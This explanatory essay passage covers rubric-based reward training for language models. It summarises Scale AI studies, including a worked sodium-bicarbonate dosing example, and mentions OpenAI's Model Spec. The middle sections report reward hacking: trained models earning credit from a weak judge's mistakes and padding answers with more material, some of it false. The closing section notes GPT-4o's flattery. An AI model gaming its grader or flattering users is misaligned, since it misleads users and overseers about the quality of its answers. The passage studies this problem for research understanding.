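A principle such as avoiding harm applies to every conversation, but developers can also write a rubric for a single question. At Scale AI, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested this on about 20,000 medical questions and a similar number of science questions. A model wrote a rubric for each question, usually from a reference answer. In one version of the method, a judge model decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was

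reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all the criteria

A verifiable reward is the simplest case of this formula, with a single criterion that a program can check.

One of the questions is how much sodium bicarbonate a man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The table applies a shortened version of the rubric, with the researchers' weights, to two invented answers. The long one recommends the full 780, and the short one recommends 150 and explains the risk.

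| Criterion | Weight | Long answer, 780 | Short answer, 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 over four hours | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why to correct only part at first | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows the calculation, then notes the safer dose | 0.7 | First half only | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Notes that the acidosis is severe and needs caution | 0.3 | First half only | No |
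| Doesn't overlook the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | No | Yes |

A strict judge gives the long answer 1.7 points out of 5.3, or 0.32, and the short one 2.6 out of 5.3, or 0.49. But if the judge gives full credit for the two criteria that the long answer only half meets, the long answer's reward rises to 0.51, and training would favour it even though it recommends five times the safe dose.

Gunjal and colleagues got better results when they gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for one overall score, which avoids fixed weights. Compared with asking for a score without a rubric, this produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a test that uses criteria written by physicians, and up to 7% on a hard multiple-choice science test.

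A further experiment shows more clearly where the expertise came from. The researchers trained the same small model in several ways on part of HealthBench and tested it on the rest:

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's score, without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
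| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A model could write rubrics about as useful as the physicians' if it had a good reference answer to work from. Human expertise still mattered, but the reference answers could supply it. The results need caution because GPT-4o-mini was the judge in training and also graded the main tests.

Developers can combine rubrics with automatic checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, describes work in which the combination did better than either alone. Other researchers use rubrics in maths to penalise solutions that reach the right number through faulty steps, because a check of the final answer would reward those solutions in full.

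### Passing the check without doing the job

A model can also pass a software test without solving the problem, as in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment. More thorough tests would have caught the faulty programs, but somebody has to think of those tests.

Rubrics are more vulnerable, because a model both interprets and applies the criteria. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied this problem at Scale AI in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge or a strong one. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, which had also supplied the rewards in Scale's 2025 study. Three leading models from different companies then checked the judges' decisions.

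Before training, the weak judge wrongly credited about 10% of the medical criteria. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a reward, including answers that benefit from the judge's mistakes. At regular intervals, Mahmoud and colleagues examined the criteria for which the model had newly gained credit. All three checking models rejected 39% of these gains, weighted by importance, early in training and 65% by the end. In science, the share rose from 63% to 75%. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't grow.

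The judges made three kinds of mistake, in roughly equal numbers. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, as in the bicarbonate example, treated something the answer only implied as stated, or accepted a related idea in place of the required one. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but only about a seventh as many.

A better judge solved only part of the problem, because the rubrics were incomplete. The three checking models preferred the answers of the medical model trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they weren't. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by about 1 point but lowered conciseness by nearly 3 and factual correctness by almost 1.

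Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a plausible reason. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to things it should avoid or get right. Listing the facts that belong in an answer is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. A model can therefore score well by adding more material, some of it false. The researchers didn't test whether rebalancing the rubrics would fix this. In the 2025 study, removing the criteria about pitfalls didn't change the score, perhaps because the model that wrote them couldn't predict the mistakes that mattered.

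The verdicts in this study all come from models, which may share blind spots. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore compared the models' decisions on individual criteria with those of medical and science experts, and found that the models agreed with the experts about as much as the experts agreed with one another. So even an experiment run almost entirely by models needed human judgements to show that its measurements were valid.

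### The document behind the grading

A developer that uses principles and rubrics to train models has to decide what those standards should say. OpenAI does this mainly in the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's "formal framework for model behavior". *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains how OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026. The new version has five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, within limits that OpenAI sets. OpenAI also dropped much of its detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need good judgement for cases no instruction covers.

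OpenAI's staff so make a few very influential choices, such as which values to include and which takes priority. But general values leave more to the judgement of whoever applies them. Whether an answer shows care is similar to the question that divided the three psychiatrists, and a model judge will resolve it the same way in every conversation unless somebody notices and objects.

A public specification at least helps outsiders tell a mistake from a decision. For example, OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged flattery, so the company could hardly have defended GPT-4o's flattery as intended. Lambert considers this a major benefit, but he warns that outsiders don't know how hard developers work to make their models follow these documents. A company that trains carefully towards a mediocre specification could end up with a very different model from one that publishes an excellent specification and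 makes little effort to follow it.
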